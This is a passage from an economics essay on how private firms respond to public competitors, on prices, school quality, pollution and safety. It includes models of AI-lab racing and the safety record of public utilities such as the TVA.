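At the time, Euromoney's *Brazilian banking* called the private banks' response cosmetic, because the lower rates went to premium clients who had no need to borrow on such terms. It mainly criticized credit cards that charged 200 percent a year, whereas the register covers loans to firms. Private banks may have competed for small businesses without cutting cardholders' rates.

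Private banks did not lend less when the public banks lent more. Plavsic (2023) compared new loans by public and private banks and found no evidence of a significant offset, and Joaquim and colleagues saw no drop in private lending either. In the standard mixed-oligopoly model, by contrast, private firms cut their output when the public firm expands. Many Brazilian firms had probably wanted to borrow more than banks would lend them at an affordable rate, so public banks could lend more without displacing private loans.

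The pressure on private banks lasted little more than a year. In 2013 officials said the public banks could not keep expanding because their balance sheets were strained and the risk of default was growing. Public and private banks both began raising their rates that year. Public banks' business borrowers had become about 20 percent more likely to fall behind on payments than private banks' business borrowers. The increase came entirely from firms already in debt.

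Earlier research cited by Joaquim and colleagues had found that a public bank's presence did not affect private banks' lending in the same market. Both results can be right if private banks ignore a cheap competitor until it can take a large part of their business.

### Better public schools in Pakistan

The studies of medicines, milk and loans measure prices. It is harder to test whether private firms also match improvements in quality, and the strongest evidence comes from a randomised trial in rural Punjab, Pakistan. Andrabi, Bau and colleagues (2023), in *Crowding in Private Quality*, studied 80 villages, each with about three public and three private schools. In a randomly chosen group of these villages, the provincial government gave grants to public schools and tried to make the parents' councils that oversaw the spending more active. By 2011 the average public school in the chosen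 villages had received about $1,740 more than the average public school in the other villages, equal to 29 percent of a year's spending.

More than 90 percent of children in these villages went to school in their own village, so each village was a separate market, and the researchers could test children in every school. Four years after most of the money arrived, scores in the public schools were about 0.2 standard deviations higher than in villages without grants. Private schools had received no grants, but their scores rose by about the same amount. For the average child in a village with grants, the gain equaled nearly half a year of schooling.

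The researchers found no evidence that the private schools scored higher because their weaker pupils left for the improved public schools. Enrolment did not shift between the two sectors, and the pupils' family backgrounds stayed much the same. Too few bad private schools closed to explain the result. However, the researchers could not follow individual pupils from one school to another, because they tested a new group of children in 2011.

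The private schools matched the public schools' improvement in results, apparently by hiring better teachers. In villages with grants, the share of private school teachers with at least a bachelor's degree was 8.6 percentage points higher than the 27 percent elsewhere, and more of them had some training in teaching. Public schools had instead hired less educated teachers on temporary contracts to reduce class sizes.

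Each sector was fixing its main weakness. Public schools had well-qualified teachers but found it almost impossible to dismiss them, while private schools could dismiss teachers easily but employed poorly qualified ones.

Competition explains this better than imitation, because the response depended on distance. Scores rose by 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations in private schools about 220 metres from the public ones, but hardly at all in those about a kilometre away. Parents in these villages care a great deal about distance, so remote private schools faced little competition from the public ones.

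Private schools also responded more where the public schools had been relatively good before the grants, because a better public school put pressure on private ones only if parents might seriously consider it. In the villages with the best public schools, private school scores rose by almost half a standard deviation. In the villages with the worst, they did not measurably rise, even though the public schools there improved as much as anywhere else.

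Public schools that were behind private schools but catching up could still threaten to take some of their pupils. In villages without grants, pupils in private schools scored almost 0.9 standard deviations higher than those in public schools, though much of that gap probably reflects differences between their families. Andrabi and colleagues estimated that private schools themselves added only slightly more to what a child learned in a year than public schools did.

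The study's main weakness is its small sample of fewer than 200 private schools. The estimated effect on their scores ranges from 0.16 to 0.32 standard deviations depending on the statistical adjustments, and the lowest estimate could be due to chance. The evidence on distance comes from only 134 schools and is even less certain. Private fees were about 10 percent higher in villages with grants. That could also be due to chance, but if the difference is real, parents may have paid for some of the improvement.

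If the results are right, an evaluation of public schools alone would miss nearly half the benefit. Every $100 of grants raised test scores by 1.2 standard deviations when only public schools were counted, and by 2.2 when private schools were included.

### Nursing homes and quality that buyers cannot judge

Families find it much harder to judge a nursing home than parents do to see whether a child is learning to read. The Swedish study *Do public nursing home care providers deliver higher quality than private providers?* argues that competition, consumer choice and reputation are all weak in this market. Once a public authority signs a contract with a provider, competition largely ends. The provider can then save money on aspects of care that the contract does not specify, and residents are protected only if they know enough to leave.

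The main evidence on how nursing homes influence each other concerns nonprofit homes. These are not government-owned, but like public firms they have no shareholders who want profits. *Competitive spillovers across nonprofit and profit nursing homes* (Grabowski and Hirth, 2003) examines whether for-profit homes give better care where nonprofits have a larger share of the market.

A simple comparison of places could mislead, since a wealthy area might attract both nonprofit homes and better for-profit ones. The study therefore used instrumental variables, a method that relies on differences in the nonprofit share that come from causes unrelated to quality. It found that a larger nonprofit share raised quality at for-profit homes. The result depends on those causes being unrelated to quality, which is hard to verify, so it is weaker evidence than a randomised trial.

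Grabowski and Hirth think nonprofit status may serve as a signal to families who cannot judge care for themselves. If those families choose nonprofit homes because they expect them not to skimp on care, more of the for-profit homes' remaining customers will be people who can recognise bad care, and a for-profit home would lose more business by providing it. Customers also sorted themselves in Chile, but with a worse result for those who stayed, because the customers who left were the ones most likely to resist a high price.

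Other research suggests that nonprofit and for-profit homes may hardly compete. Cho and Zhu argue that nonprofits choose higher quality and higher prices to avoid competing with for-profit homes and to serve residents who care more about quality. In Germany, Grant, Kesternich and Van Biesebroeck found much stronger competition between homes with the same type of ownership than between the two types (*Entry Decisions and Asymmetric Competition Between Non-Profit and For-Profit Homes*). If nonprofits serve a separate group of customers, a for-profit home has little reason to copy them.

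For-profit nursing homes can also influence nonprofit ones. Bowblis, Brunt and Grabowski (2016), in *Competitive Spillovers and Regulatory Exploitation by Skilled Nursing Facilities*, studied how American nursing homes classified patients when billing Medicare. Nonprofits were less likely to use the categories that paid the most. But where for-profit homes dominated the market, both kinds of home put more patients in those categories. A public firm meant to set an example could likewise adopt its competitors' practices, especially if it is small.

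### What went with matching, sorting and no response

| Market | Private response | Could buyers judge what they were getting? | Could they easily use the alternative? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicines, Chile | Prices rose 1% | Yes | Only by travelling further and accepting less choice |
| Milk, Mexico | Prices fell 2.3% | Yes | Yes, with a ration card and a queue |
| Business loans, Brazil | Gap with public rates narrowed by 3 to 6 points | Yes | Only after public banks expanded |
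| Village schools, Pakistan | Test scores rose about 0.2 standard deviations | Largely | Yes, if the public school was near and fairly good |
| Nursing homes, United States | Quality rose with the nonprofit share | Poorly | Often not |

The markets differ so much that comparisons between countries are only suggestive. Comparisons within each country are more reliable, and they point in a similar direction. In Pakistan the private schools that improved were near public schools, or near good ones. In Chile private pharmacies' prices rose by 0.7 percent where most of them were close to a public pharmacy and by 1.3 percent where they were further away. Atal and colleagues advise caution here, because most public pharmacies opened near private ones and little is known about how distance affects people's choice of pharmacy. Still, the difference is what one would expect if a nearby public competitor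 puts some pressure on prices.

Private firms matched a public competitor when customers they wanted to keep could realistically switch, even if few had done so. In Pakistan, enrolment hardly changed, perhaps because the private schools improved before parents had a reason to move their children. A small market share is therefore poor evidence that a public firm has no influence on its competitors.

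Customers sorted themselves between the public and private firms where the public offer was much cheaper but clearly worse in other ways, even when they could judge what they were getting. Chileans could buy the same drug for much less from the public seller, but they also knew about the distance and the queues, so they could choose according to which mattered more to them. Good information helps customers compare two firms, but it makes the firms compete only if enough customers are close to indifferent between them.

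Private firms did not respond where few of their customers could have switched to the public provider. Brazil's public banks had little influence on private banks' rates while they made few loans, and the worst public schools in Punjab, Pakistan, had little influence on private schools even as the public schools improved. Both public providers already charged much less than private ones, but the banks needed more capacity and the schools needed better quality before private competitors had to respond.

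A very large public programme can drive private firms out before they can match it. Andrabi and colleagues cite increased funding for public schools in New York City and a school-building programme in the Dominican Republic that cost 4 percent of national income. Private schools closed in both places, and pupils moved to public ones. The Pakistani grants were small enough that a private school could afford to keep up.

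## Competing on safety: when rivals match, offset or move downmarket

Private schools in Punjab had to respond to better public schools because parents could judge what their children were learning. Buyers often cannot judge safety in the same way. An airline passenger cannot inspect the engines, and a patient cannot tell from the label how carefully a factory made the tablets. The harm may also fall mainly on people who bought nothing, such as the neighbours of a chemical plant that leaks.

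Suppose a safeguard would cost a firm $6 million and prevent $10 million of expected harm: $2 million to the firm, $3 million to its customers and $5 million to outsiders. A public firm that counts all the harm would install the safeguard. A private firm would count only its own $2 million, plus whatever extra its customers would pay for a safer product. Customers would pay nothing extra for a safeguard they can't see and at most $3 million for one they can, so the private firm would gain at most $5 million, less than the safeguard costs.

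A public rival that installs the safeguard changes this calculation only if it draws away customers, changes a danger that both firms face, or changes how fast the private firm must work to stay ahead. Economists have modelled all three effects, though until recently they mostly wrote about quality, pollution and research rather than safety.

### Safety that buyers can see

If buyers can see how safe a product is, safety works like any other kind of quality. Laine and Ma (2017), in *Quality and competition between public and private firms*, modelled a market with one public and one private firm, in which everyone buys one unit. A buyer who gets quality q at price p gains

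v × q − p

where v is how much that buyer values quality. Everyone prefers higher quality, but some people will pay more for it than others. A better product costs more to make, and each further improvement costs more than the last. The two firms choose their qualities at the same time, see each other's choice, and then set prices. The public firm maximises social welfare.

The private firm always chooses a higher or lower quality than the public firm, because if their quality were the same, competition would push both prices down to cost and the private firm would make no profit. Two private firms would choose qualities too far apart, because the more their products differ, the less they have to compete on price.

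Laine and Ma give an example in which buyers' values of v range evenly from 10 to 11, and a unit of quality q costs q²/2 to make. When a public firm competes with a private one, one chooses a quality of 10.25 and the other 10.75, the best possible outcome for society. Two private firms would choose 9.75 and 11.25, and each would charge $0.75 above cost instead of $0.25.

Either firm could sell the higher quality, 10.75. If the public firm does, the private firm sells 10.25, half a point more than the worse of two private firms would offer. If the private firm does, it sells half a point less than the better of two private firms would offer. A government that wants to raise private firms' safety therefore needs its own firm to sell the higher quality.

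However, pushing the public firm up the market can push the private firm down it. Suppose the government fixes its firm's quality in advance. In this example, the private firm's best response is

(public quality + 22) / 3 if it sells the better product

(public quality + 20) / 3 if it sells the worse one

and it earns more from the better product only while public quality is below 10.5.

| Public quality | Private quality | Average quality bought |
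|---|---|---|
| 10.25 | 10.75 | 10.50 |
| 10.45 | 10.82 | 10.58 |
| 10.55 | 10.18 | 10.42 |
| 10.75 | 10.25 | 10.50 |

On either side of 10.5, the private firm matches a third of any improvement by the public firm. But when the public firm raises its quality from 10.45 to 10.55, the private firm switches from the buyers who care most about quality to those who care least, and the average quality that people buy falls. Laine and Ma show that their general model also has a single switching point. A government that raised its firm's standard gradually could see good results at every step until the one that sent the private firm downmarket.

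In real markets, the public provider sometimes offers higher quality than its private rivals and sometimes lower. Laine and Ma point out that the best universities in the American Northeast are private, while many public universities in California and other western states are better than the private colleges there. Brunello and Rocco (2008) modelled a government that sets the standard of public schools before a private school chooses its own. According to Poyago-Theotoky's survey, the public school had the lower standard when the model used realistic numbers for the United States, but the higher one when it used numbers for Italy.

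Which position is better for society seems to depend on how much most buyers value quality. Laine and Ma compared welfare under six distributions of that value. Welfare was higher with the public firm at the bottom of the market when most buyers placed a low value on quality, and with it at the top when most placed a high value on it. This could conflict with using the public firm as a safety yardstick. In a market where most people want something cheap, the public firm does the most good by selling a decent cheap product, which leaves the private firm to set the higher standard.

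Grilo (1994), in *Mixed Duopoly under Vertical Differenciation*, proved that a public firm could bring about the ideal qualities if both firms had the same costs. Laine and Ma found that this holds only for special distributions of v. Otherwise both firms' qualities are too low or both are too high. If they are too low, a public firm that commits to a somewhat higher quality also raises the private firm's.

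Ishibashi and Kaneko (2008) assumed that all buyers value quality equally but prefer different firms, for example because one is closer. According to Poyago-Theotoky, they found that the public firm provides too little quality and the private firm too much. Giving the public firm some interest in profit improves the outcome but does not fully correct it.

These models assume that buyers can see quality and get all the benefit from it. If buyers can't see it, a private firm can claim to be as safe as its public rival and save the expense. A private firm may do little damage by selling a cheaper, riskier product to people who knowingly accept the risk, but the damage is greater if bystanders bear it. Nabin and colleagues (2014) treated higher quality as cleaner production, and according to Poyago-Theotoky they concluded that a public monopoly would do better than a private or part-private firm,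 because neither properly accounts for the harm to outsiders.

### Safety that protects outsiders

In models of pollution, buyers care only about the price. Poyago-Theotoky sets out the usual framework, in which a firm that makes q units emits

e = q − m

where m is the pollution it prevents. Preventing pollution costs money, and each further unit costs more to prevent than the last. The government may also charge a tax on each unit emitted.

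A private firm cuts pollution until cutting one more unit would cost as much as the tax on that unit. The public firm's efforts to cut its own pollution don't affect this decision, so without a tax the private firm cuts nothing, however clean its rival is. The public firm cuts pollution until cutting one more unit would cost as much as the harm that unit would do.

The public firm still affects private emissions through output. In the market from the standard output model, two private firms sell 25 units each at $50. Suppose each unit of pollution does $20 of harm and preventing m units costs m²/2.

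| Firms | Price | Emissions of first firm | Emissions of second firm | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two private | $50 | 25 | 25 | $2,125 |
| Public firm ignores harm, private rival | $40 | 40 | 20 | $2,000 |
| Public firm counts harm, private rival | $48 | 8 | 24 | $2,328 |
| The same, with a $10 tax on emissions | $50 | 10 | 10 | $2,450 |

A public firm that ignores pollution does more harm than good here, because it sells more than a private firm would and so pollutes more. Once it takes the harm into account, it cuts its emissions from 40 to 8. Its rival picks up a third of the sales it gives up, so the rival's emissions rise from 20 to 24, which offsets an eighth of the reduction. A rival whose costs did not rise with output would pick up half of the lost sales, and if new firms could enter freely, they might replace all of them.

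The public firm therefore makes the industry cleaner mainly by being clean itself, so it needs a large market share to have much effect. The private firm prevents pollution because of the tax, which more than halves its emissions even when set at half the true harm.

Firms with market power already sell too little, and a tax makes them sell even less. A public firm can correct this. Two private firms facing the $10 tax would sell 45 units in total, while a public and a private firm sell 50. Bárcena-Ruiz and Garzón (2006) used this argument against privatizing public firms in polluting industries. Poyago-Theotoky reports that, in their model, privatization raises welfare only if enough private firms compete to keep output up.

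Lambertini (2013) argued that a single public firm that counts environmental harm can sometimes be enough to achieve the best possible outcome. Here, welfare with such a firm falls short of the best possible level of $2,533. Pal and Saha (2014) found that a government can achieve the best outcome in a two-firm market by keeping one firm public, subsidising pollution prevention and taxing output. A tax on pollution alone would not achieve it.

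The government also has to pay for its firm. Quarta and Zanaj (2019) modelled a government that runs a public hospital and spends money on reducing pollution. The hospital raised the average quality of care, but pollution was higher than with two private hospitals, because the government had to divide its money between the two.

### A danger that all firms share

Private firms have their own reason to prevent some disasters. An accident at one nuclear plant can turn voters against all nuclear plants, so each owner benefits when its rivals are careful. This may also lead an owner to rely on its rivals' precautions instead of taking its own.

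Here is an invented example. A public and a private firm both pay for research into a hazard, and both can use all of the results. Let g be the public firm's effort, s the private firm's effort and T = g + s their total. The private firm's benefit is 2T − T²/2, which rises more slowly as T grows because the early research prevents the likeliest accidents. Its own effort costs s², so it chooses s to maximise

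2(g + s) − (g + s)²/2 − s²

The best choice is

s = (2 − g) / 3

When the public firm raises its effort from 0.5 to 1, the private firm cuts its own from 0.5 to 0.33. The cut saves the private firm money but offsets a third of the public firm's increase, so total effort rises from 1 to 1.33 instead of 1.5. The industry is safer, but an observer who looked only at private effort would think the policy had backfired.

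The private firm offsets the public one because their efforts go into a common pool. Suppose instead that each firm has to prevent its own accidents, and an accident at either would ruin both. If the private firm's business is worth $100 million as long as neither has an accident, and the public firm has a 50 percent chance of avoiding one, then each percentage point the private firm adds to its own chance is worth $0.5 million. If the public firm's chance rises to 90 percent, the same percentage point is worth $0.9 million. The danger is shared just as widely as in the pooled case, but the private firm now has more reason to match the public firm's improvement, because its own care is less likely to be wasted.

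### Research races

In a research race, firms compete to make a discovery first. Delbono and Denicolò, in *Regulating Innovative Activity* (1991; journal version 1993), studied a race in which the winner takes the whole reward and nobody can copy the result. Private firms then spend too much because they duplicate each other's work. If one of two private firms becomes publicly owned, both spend less. The discovery comes later on average, but welfare is higher.

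When the public firm holds back, its rival does too, which is the direction of matching that matters for safety. However, the model does not include accidents. The gain comes from avoiding duplicated research, so showing that a slower race is also safer would require a separate argument.

The private firm also spends less when imitation is easy, but for a different reason. *Research-and-Development Competition in a Mixed Duopoly under Uncertainty and Easy Imitation* (Poyago-Theotoky, 1998) starts from the problem that firms spend too little on discoveries that rivals can copy. A public firm fills part of the gap, and in the model it even spends more than would be ideal. The private firm offsets this by spending less than it would against another private firm. Whether welfare is higher depends on the size of the innovation.

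Although safety research is often easy to copy, this second result may not be the better guide to it, because firms may combine their own research with what they learn from others. The private firm's response can then go either way. *Public Policy towards R&D in a Mixed Duopoly with Spillovers*, by Gil Moltó, Poyago-Theotoky and Zikos, models research that lowers production costs, with a fraction β of each firm's cost reduction passing to the other for free. When the public firm does more research, the private firm does less if β is below 0.33 and more if β is above it.

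More public research makes the public firm a stronger competitor, which reduces the private firm's sales and so its gain from cutting costs. But any results that leak to the private firm lower its costs, so it sells more and gains more from cutting costs further. Both effects are small. According to the model's equations, 100 extra units of public research reduce private research by about 6 units when no results leak, and raise it by about 7 when all of them do.

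In this model, copied research adds to a firm's own research. But a firm that can copy a finished discovery has no need to make it again, so a safety technique that works without modification would tend to reduce private effort, while one that each firm has to adapt to its own product might increase it.

A public firm is also more likely to share its research results, because it has little reason to keep them secret. *Disclosure of R&D knowledge in a mixed duopoly* (2020) models a public firm and a private firm that each decide how much to reveal. It reports that the public firm reveals everything and the private firm nothing, provided they choose their research spending independently.

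### Races that trade safety for speed

In the races that most concern AI researchers, a firm can move faster by taking less care. Here is a second invented example. A private and a public firm are racing to bring out a new product, and each picks a level of risk between 0 and 1. More risk saves time. If the private firm picks x and the public firm picks y, the private firm wins with probability x/(x + y). The chance that its product then causes no disaster is 1 − x. It gets the prize only if it wins and avoids disaster, so it maximises

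x(1 − x) / (x + y)

which gives

x = −y + √(y² + y)

Two private firms would each pick a risk of 0.33. If one becomes publicly owned and cuts its risk to 0.10, the other cuts its own to 0.23, a little under half as large a reduction, because it can take more care against a slower rival and still be likely to win. The chance that the race ends in disaster falls from 33 to 19 percent. It would have fallen only to 28 percent if the private firm had not responded.

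Adding a public firm to a race is very different from converting a private one:

| Contestants | Risk each private firm takes | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Two private | 0.33 | 33% |
| One private, one public at 0.10 | 0.23 | 19% |
| Three private | 0.40 | 40% |
| Two private, one public at 0.10 | 0.36 | 33% |

If the government takes over one of three private firms and makes it cautious, the other two barely slow down, since they are still racing each other. If it instead founds a cautious third firm alongside two private ones, the private firms take more risk than before, because even a careful new competitor adds pressure, and the chance of disaster hardly changes. I find this second result the most worrying for anyone who wants to found a public firm to slow a race, although it depends on the private firms treating the newcomer as a serious competitor.

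Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016) wrote one of the early formal models of such a race between AI developers. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, credits them with showing how the value of arriving first can weaken the incentive to be safe. Gan models three private labs to try to measure how much of the danger comes from this race. The model runs from the point where AI can automate machine-learning engineering to the point where it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab decides how much of its computing power to use to make its AI more capable, and a catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three.

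The racing labs cover this distance in 18 months, but they would take 69 months under a common rule that served their joint interest. The chance of catastrophe is 75 percent in the race and 4.1 percent under the rule. The 75 percent is an assumption taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the comparison between the two cases is more informative than either number.

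Labs race in this model because each wants the prize for arriving first and bears only part of the danger that its speed creates. When the starting risk is 75 percent, removing the contest for the prize while still leaving each lab bearing only part of the danger closes more than 90 percent of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule. When the starting risk is 25 percent, it closes 69 percent. These shares depend on which cause is removed first. Averaging over both orders, Gan attributes 65 percent of the gap to the contest at the higher starting risk and 44 percent at the lower.

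When one lab slows down alone, its rivals slow down only part of the way, so the industry benefits much less than if every lab followed the rule. Gan adds that the rivals' response depends on how the prize works and does not necessarily reinforce the first lab's restraint. More safety research is a weak substitute for slowing down. If every lab raised its share of computing power for safety from 5 to 25 percent but kept racing, the risk would fall only from 75 to 54 percent.

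Publishing research works better in the model. If every lab immediately published its findings on capability, none could get ahead, and all would choose the slower pace. But a public firm that published while its rivals kept their results secret would not have this effect, because the rivals could use its discoveries and still build a lead with their own.

The gap between what the winner and the loser receive may affect risk-taking more than the caution of any one competitor. In the invented race, if the loser gets half the prize as long as the winner avoids disaster, two private firms would each take a risk of 0.20. If the winner takes everything, a private firm would take a risk of 0.23 even against a very cautious public rival.

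*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses similar reasoning to argue for restraint between countries. A country's payoff is 1 if it wins safely and 1 − W if it loses safely, where W is the winner's advantage. If two evenly matched countries both pause, each can expect 1 − W/2. If racing lowers the chance of a safe outcome to 85 percent, a country that breaks the pause can expect at most 0.85, so neither gains by breaking it when W is below 0.3.

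### Leaders, laggards and secrets

In most of these models each firm chooses once, but real competitors can watch each other and change speed. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can do this while safety knowledge improves at a steady rate. Disaster becomes possible only when the more advanced firm's capability exceeds what is safe, and a disaster ends both firms' profits.

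Suppose profits grow by 10 percent a year if both firms develop at full speed, and safety knowledge advances half as fast as that. Keeping pace with safety costs them half of that growth, 5 percent a year. If racing brings a constant risk of disaster of more than 5 percent a year, both are better off keeping pace. In general, this is the case when

risk of disaster per year > (1 − g) × growth of profits at full speed

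where g is the speed of safety progress as a fraction of full speed.

Each firm may still race, because it earns more by pulling ahead alone than by advancing together with its rival. Fudenberg and Koh found that, of the two outcomes, only racing is an equilibrium when the danger is low, and only restraint when it is high. In between, either can be an equilibrium, because each firm's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. A public firm that visibly commits to restraint would probably be most useful in this middle range, where it could change those expectations. The firms in their model care only about profit, but Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier to sustain if the firms counted even part of the harm to society, as a public firm should.

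In this model, a public firm that is already behind can't reduce the danger by slowing down, because the risk depends on the more advanced firm. Secrecy also makes restraint harder. If a firm can hide its latest AI models for a time, it can build a larger lead before its rival reacts, so it gains more by cheating.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) examines when countries use a technology before they have learned to make it safe. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the country behind is not very capable, that country does not use the risky technology unless it catches up. If the rivals are strongly hostile and the country behind is capable, it may use the technology while still behind.

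Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had pairs of participants choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development without knowing how long the race would last. Falling behind led them to choose the unsafe option. The data did not support the planned comparison between levels of risk, so there is no good evidence that greater danger made participants more careful, as it does for firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model. The participants were individuals playing a simplified game, and a company's board might behave differently. Still, a public firm that took the lead could make its private rivals more reckless, even if it was safe itself.

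### Which response to expect

One public firm, such as a chemical company with private competitors, can get several of these responses at once. If it publishes research on a toxic ingredient they all use, its competitors will probably do less of that research themselves. If one bad accident could lead to a ban on the ingredient, the public company's good safety record gives them more reason to protect their plants. They will not copy its leak-proof tanks if only the neighbours benefit, unless a tax or the courts make them pay for leaks. If it spends longer testing new products, they may do the same, provided it was one of the main companies they were trying to beat.

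A government therefore has to assess each safety practice separately, asking whether buyers can see it, who suffers without it, whether rivals can use the results for free, and whether it slows a firm down in a race. It also has to consider how many other private firms there are, since each one weakens the public firm's influence on the rest. Finally, it has to consider how strict the public firm's standard is, because a private firm may follow a moderate standard but abandon the top of the market when faced with a strict one.

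All these models assume that private firms already know what safety costs, so they leave out the kind of demonstration the TVA gave with its low rates. In the example at the start of this section, the safeguard cost $6 million, and a private firm whose customers could see it would gain at most $5 million from installing it. If a public firm showed that the safeguard could be installed for $4 million, that private firm would install it voluntarily. A private firm whose customers could not see the safeguard would gain only $2 million and would still refuse.

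## Whether public ownership makes a firm safer

A public firm can show its rivals that a safeguard is affordable only if it installs the safeguard itself. Most models of competition on safety assume that it will, because the public firm in them aims for social welfare. Real public firms also have tight budgets, managers with careers to protect and owners who face elections. The evidence on their safety is mixed, and some of it favours private firms.

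### Why a public firm might be safer

Shareholders can lose only what they have invested, which weakens a private firm's reason to prevent a very large disaster. Suppose a company is worth $1 billion and has a 1 percent chance each year of an accident that would do $10 billion of harm. A safeguard costing $30 million a year would prevent it. The expected harm is $100 million a year, so the safeguard is worth buying, but shareholders would bear only $10 million of that harm, less than the safeguard costs. A government would probably have to help the victims whoever owned the company, so a government owner has more reason to pay for the safeguard.

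Public firms may also have duties that private ones lack. The TVA's founding law made it responsible for developing a region. As a federal agency, it must study the environmental effects of a major project and invite comments before going ahead. Citizens can request its documents under the Freedom of Information Act, and Congress can question its directors.

A public firm's managers may still have priorities other than safety. *Not Just Another Utility* (Welton, Phillips and Luke, 2025), a study of how the TVA is governed, reports that the TVA's board until recently tied the chief executive's bonus to how reliably its coal, gas and nuclear plants ran. Such a bonus encourages good maintenance, but it does not reward protecting people who live near the plants, and it might discourage shutting a plant down for a safety check.

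Public scrutiny can also affect what a firm reports more than what it does. Bizet (2017) studied local monitoring of France's nuclear stations, which belong to the state-controlled company EDF. Monitoring made the stations follow the reporting rules more closely, but it did not make them take more care. A closely watched public firm could therefore report more incidents than a private rival that is no safer.

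### Air pollution and drinking water

*When Governments Regulate Governments* (Konisky and Teodoro, 2016) compared how often public and private facilities broke two American laws, the Clean Air Act and the Safe Drinking Water Act. The Clean Air Act records covered about 3,100 power plants and 1,000 hospitals from 2000 to 2011. The Safe Drinking Water Act records covered about 4,300 water utilities, each serving at least 10,000 people, from 2010 to 2013. Governments owned 11 percent of the power plants, 18 percent of the hospitals and 89 percent of the water utilities.

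Public facilities did worse on all four measures:

| Violation | Average for all facilities | Excess at public facilities, relative to the average |
|---|---|---|
| Any air-pollution violation | 11% of facilities a year | 9% |
| High-priority air-pollution violation | 5% of facilities a year | 20% |
| Health violation in drinking water | 0.15 per utility a year | 14% |
| Failure to test or report water quality | 0.69 per utility a year | 29% |

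The differences are modest in absolute terms. When the average violation rate is 5 percent, a rate 20 percent higher means one more violator per hundred plants and hospitals. The figure for testing and reporting is probably the best indicator of management, because a utility can always take its samples on time, even though it may draw on a polluted river through no fault of its own.

Regulators were also more lenient with public violators, which were about 20 percent less likely than private ones to pay a fine for breaking the air-pollution law. Public violators were slightly less likely to face any punishment under that law, or formal action under the drinking-water law, but those two differences could be due to chance.

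In Konisky and Teodoro's theory, a facility obeys a rule when

cost of complying < (chance of a penalty × size of the penalty) + other losses from breaking the rule

Suppose a rule requires plants to install a filter that costs $10 million. A private plant without one has a 60 percent chance of a $15 million fine and would also lose $2 million of business to competitors. Breaking the rule would cost it $11 million on average, so it buys the filter. A public plant's chance of a fine is a fifth lower, at 48 percent, and it has no competitors. Breaking the rule would cost it only $7.2 million on average, so it doesn't buy the filter. The regulator would have to threaten a fine of almost $21 million to make buying the filter worthwhile for the public plant, and the public, which the regulator is supposed to protect, would pay any fine.

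Complying can also be harder for a public plant, because its managers may need politicians to approve higher charges. A public plant has a better chance than a private firm of persuading a court or legislature to overturn a penalty. Regulators know this, and they cannot credibly threaten to close a city's only water supplier.

The study accounted for a polluter's size, state, past violations and local incomes, but not for a power plant's fuel or age. If public plants were older or burned more coal, that could explain part of the difference. When Konisky and Teodoro included every kind of large polluter instead of only power plants and hospitals, public facilities still did worse, but the difference could have been due to chance. Only 15 of the 346 public power plants were federal, so the results are better evidence about town utilities than about the TVA.

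An earlier study of drinking-water violations, by Wallsten and Kosec in 2008, had instead concluded that ownership made little difference once they accounted for other factors. Konisky and Teodoro reply that the 2008 analysis did contain several differences between public and private utilities, broadly in line with their own findings. On either reading, there is no sign that public ownership by itself makes a utility more careful.

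### Nuclear reactors under merchant owners

If profit led firms to neglect safety, American nuclear plants should have become less safe when they began competing for profit. From the late 1990s, price-regulated utilities sold about half of the country's reactors to merchant companies, which sell power at market prices. Hausman compared the change in safety at those reactors with the change at reactors that utilities kept (*Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, 2014).

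Safety improved at the reactors that were sold. They had fewer fires, fewer unplanned changes in power that signal a malfunction, and fewer serious enforcement actions, and their workers received less radiation. The estimates are imprecise because such events are rare. Other research found that the same reactors generated considerably more electricity after the sales, so their owners had not made them safer by running them less.

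Hausman's explanation is that a reactor is expensive to build but cheap to run, so its owner loses a lot of money whenever it stops. If a 1,000-megawatt reactor earns 3 cents per kWh above its running costs, each day offline costs $720,000. A merchant company bears that loss itself, while a price-regulated utility may recover some of it from customers. The profit motive therefore helps safety when a dangerous fault also interrupts production. It protects much less against dangers such as a weak wall around a waste pond, which costs the owner nothing until it collapses.

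Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, repeated the analysis after correcting what they considered errors in its data and method. They found a much smaller improvement, which was no longer statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman published a response. The claim that the sales made reactors safer is in doubt, but neither analysis supports the fear that the sales made reactors more dangerous.

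The sellers were mostly investor-owned utilities, so these studies test the effect of stronger profit incentives, not state ownership. They are still relevant to public firms, because a public firm that can pass the cost of an outage on to its customers has even less to lose from one than a regulated utility does.

Hausman cautions that small incidents may be a poor guide to the risk of a catastrophe, and that an owner about to close a reactor may skip repairs. Hausman also notes that the argument depends on a strict regulator that can shut down an unsafe plant. Otherwise, an owner could keep running it and avoid the loss from a shutdown.

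### The TVA's accidents

In March 1975, workers using a candle to look for air leaks at the TVA's Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama accidentally set fire to the foam around some electrical cables. The fire damaged more than 1,600 cables and disabled important cooling systems at one reactor, which the operators had to cool by other means. *Can Nuclear Power Compete* (Rothwell 1992) lists the fire among the accidents that slowed the licensing of new American reactors in the late 1970s. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal safety regulator, later tightened its fire rules for the whole industry. The TVA therefore changed the safety practices of private companies, but only because its accident led a regulator to act.

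The TVA had by then begun one of the most ambitious nuclear programmes in the world, with plans for twenty reactors. In 1985 it shut down all five that were licensed to run, because of safety and management problems. The first restarted in 1988 and the last in 2007.

The worst accident at a TVA coal plant happened in December 2008, when an earth wall failed at Kingston, Tennessee, and released more than a billion gallons of coal-ash sludge. The cleanup cost over $1 billion. Welton and colleagues report that the TVA's cleanup contractor would not let its 900 workers wear dust masks, and they cite reporting that the TVA knew and helped cover it up. About 200 workers sued the contractor and won before a jury, but the case was not settled until 2023. By then, nearly 60 workers had died of illnesses that Welton and colleagues link to the cleanup.

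The TVA also fought environmental rules. In the 1970s it argued that equipment to clean the smoke from its coal plants cost more than it was worth, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had to bring a series of enforcement actions before the TVA gave in. When the Supreme Court stopped its Tellico Dam in 1978 to protect an endangered fish, the TVA got Congress to exempt the dam from the law, which few private companies could have done.

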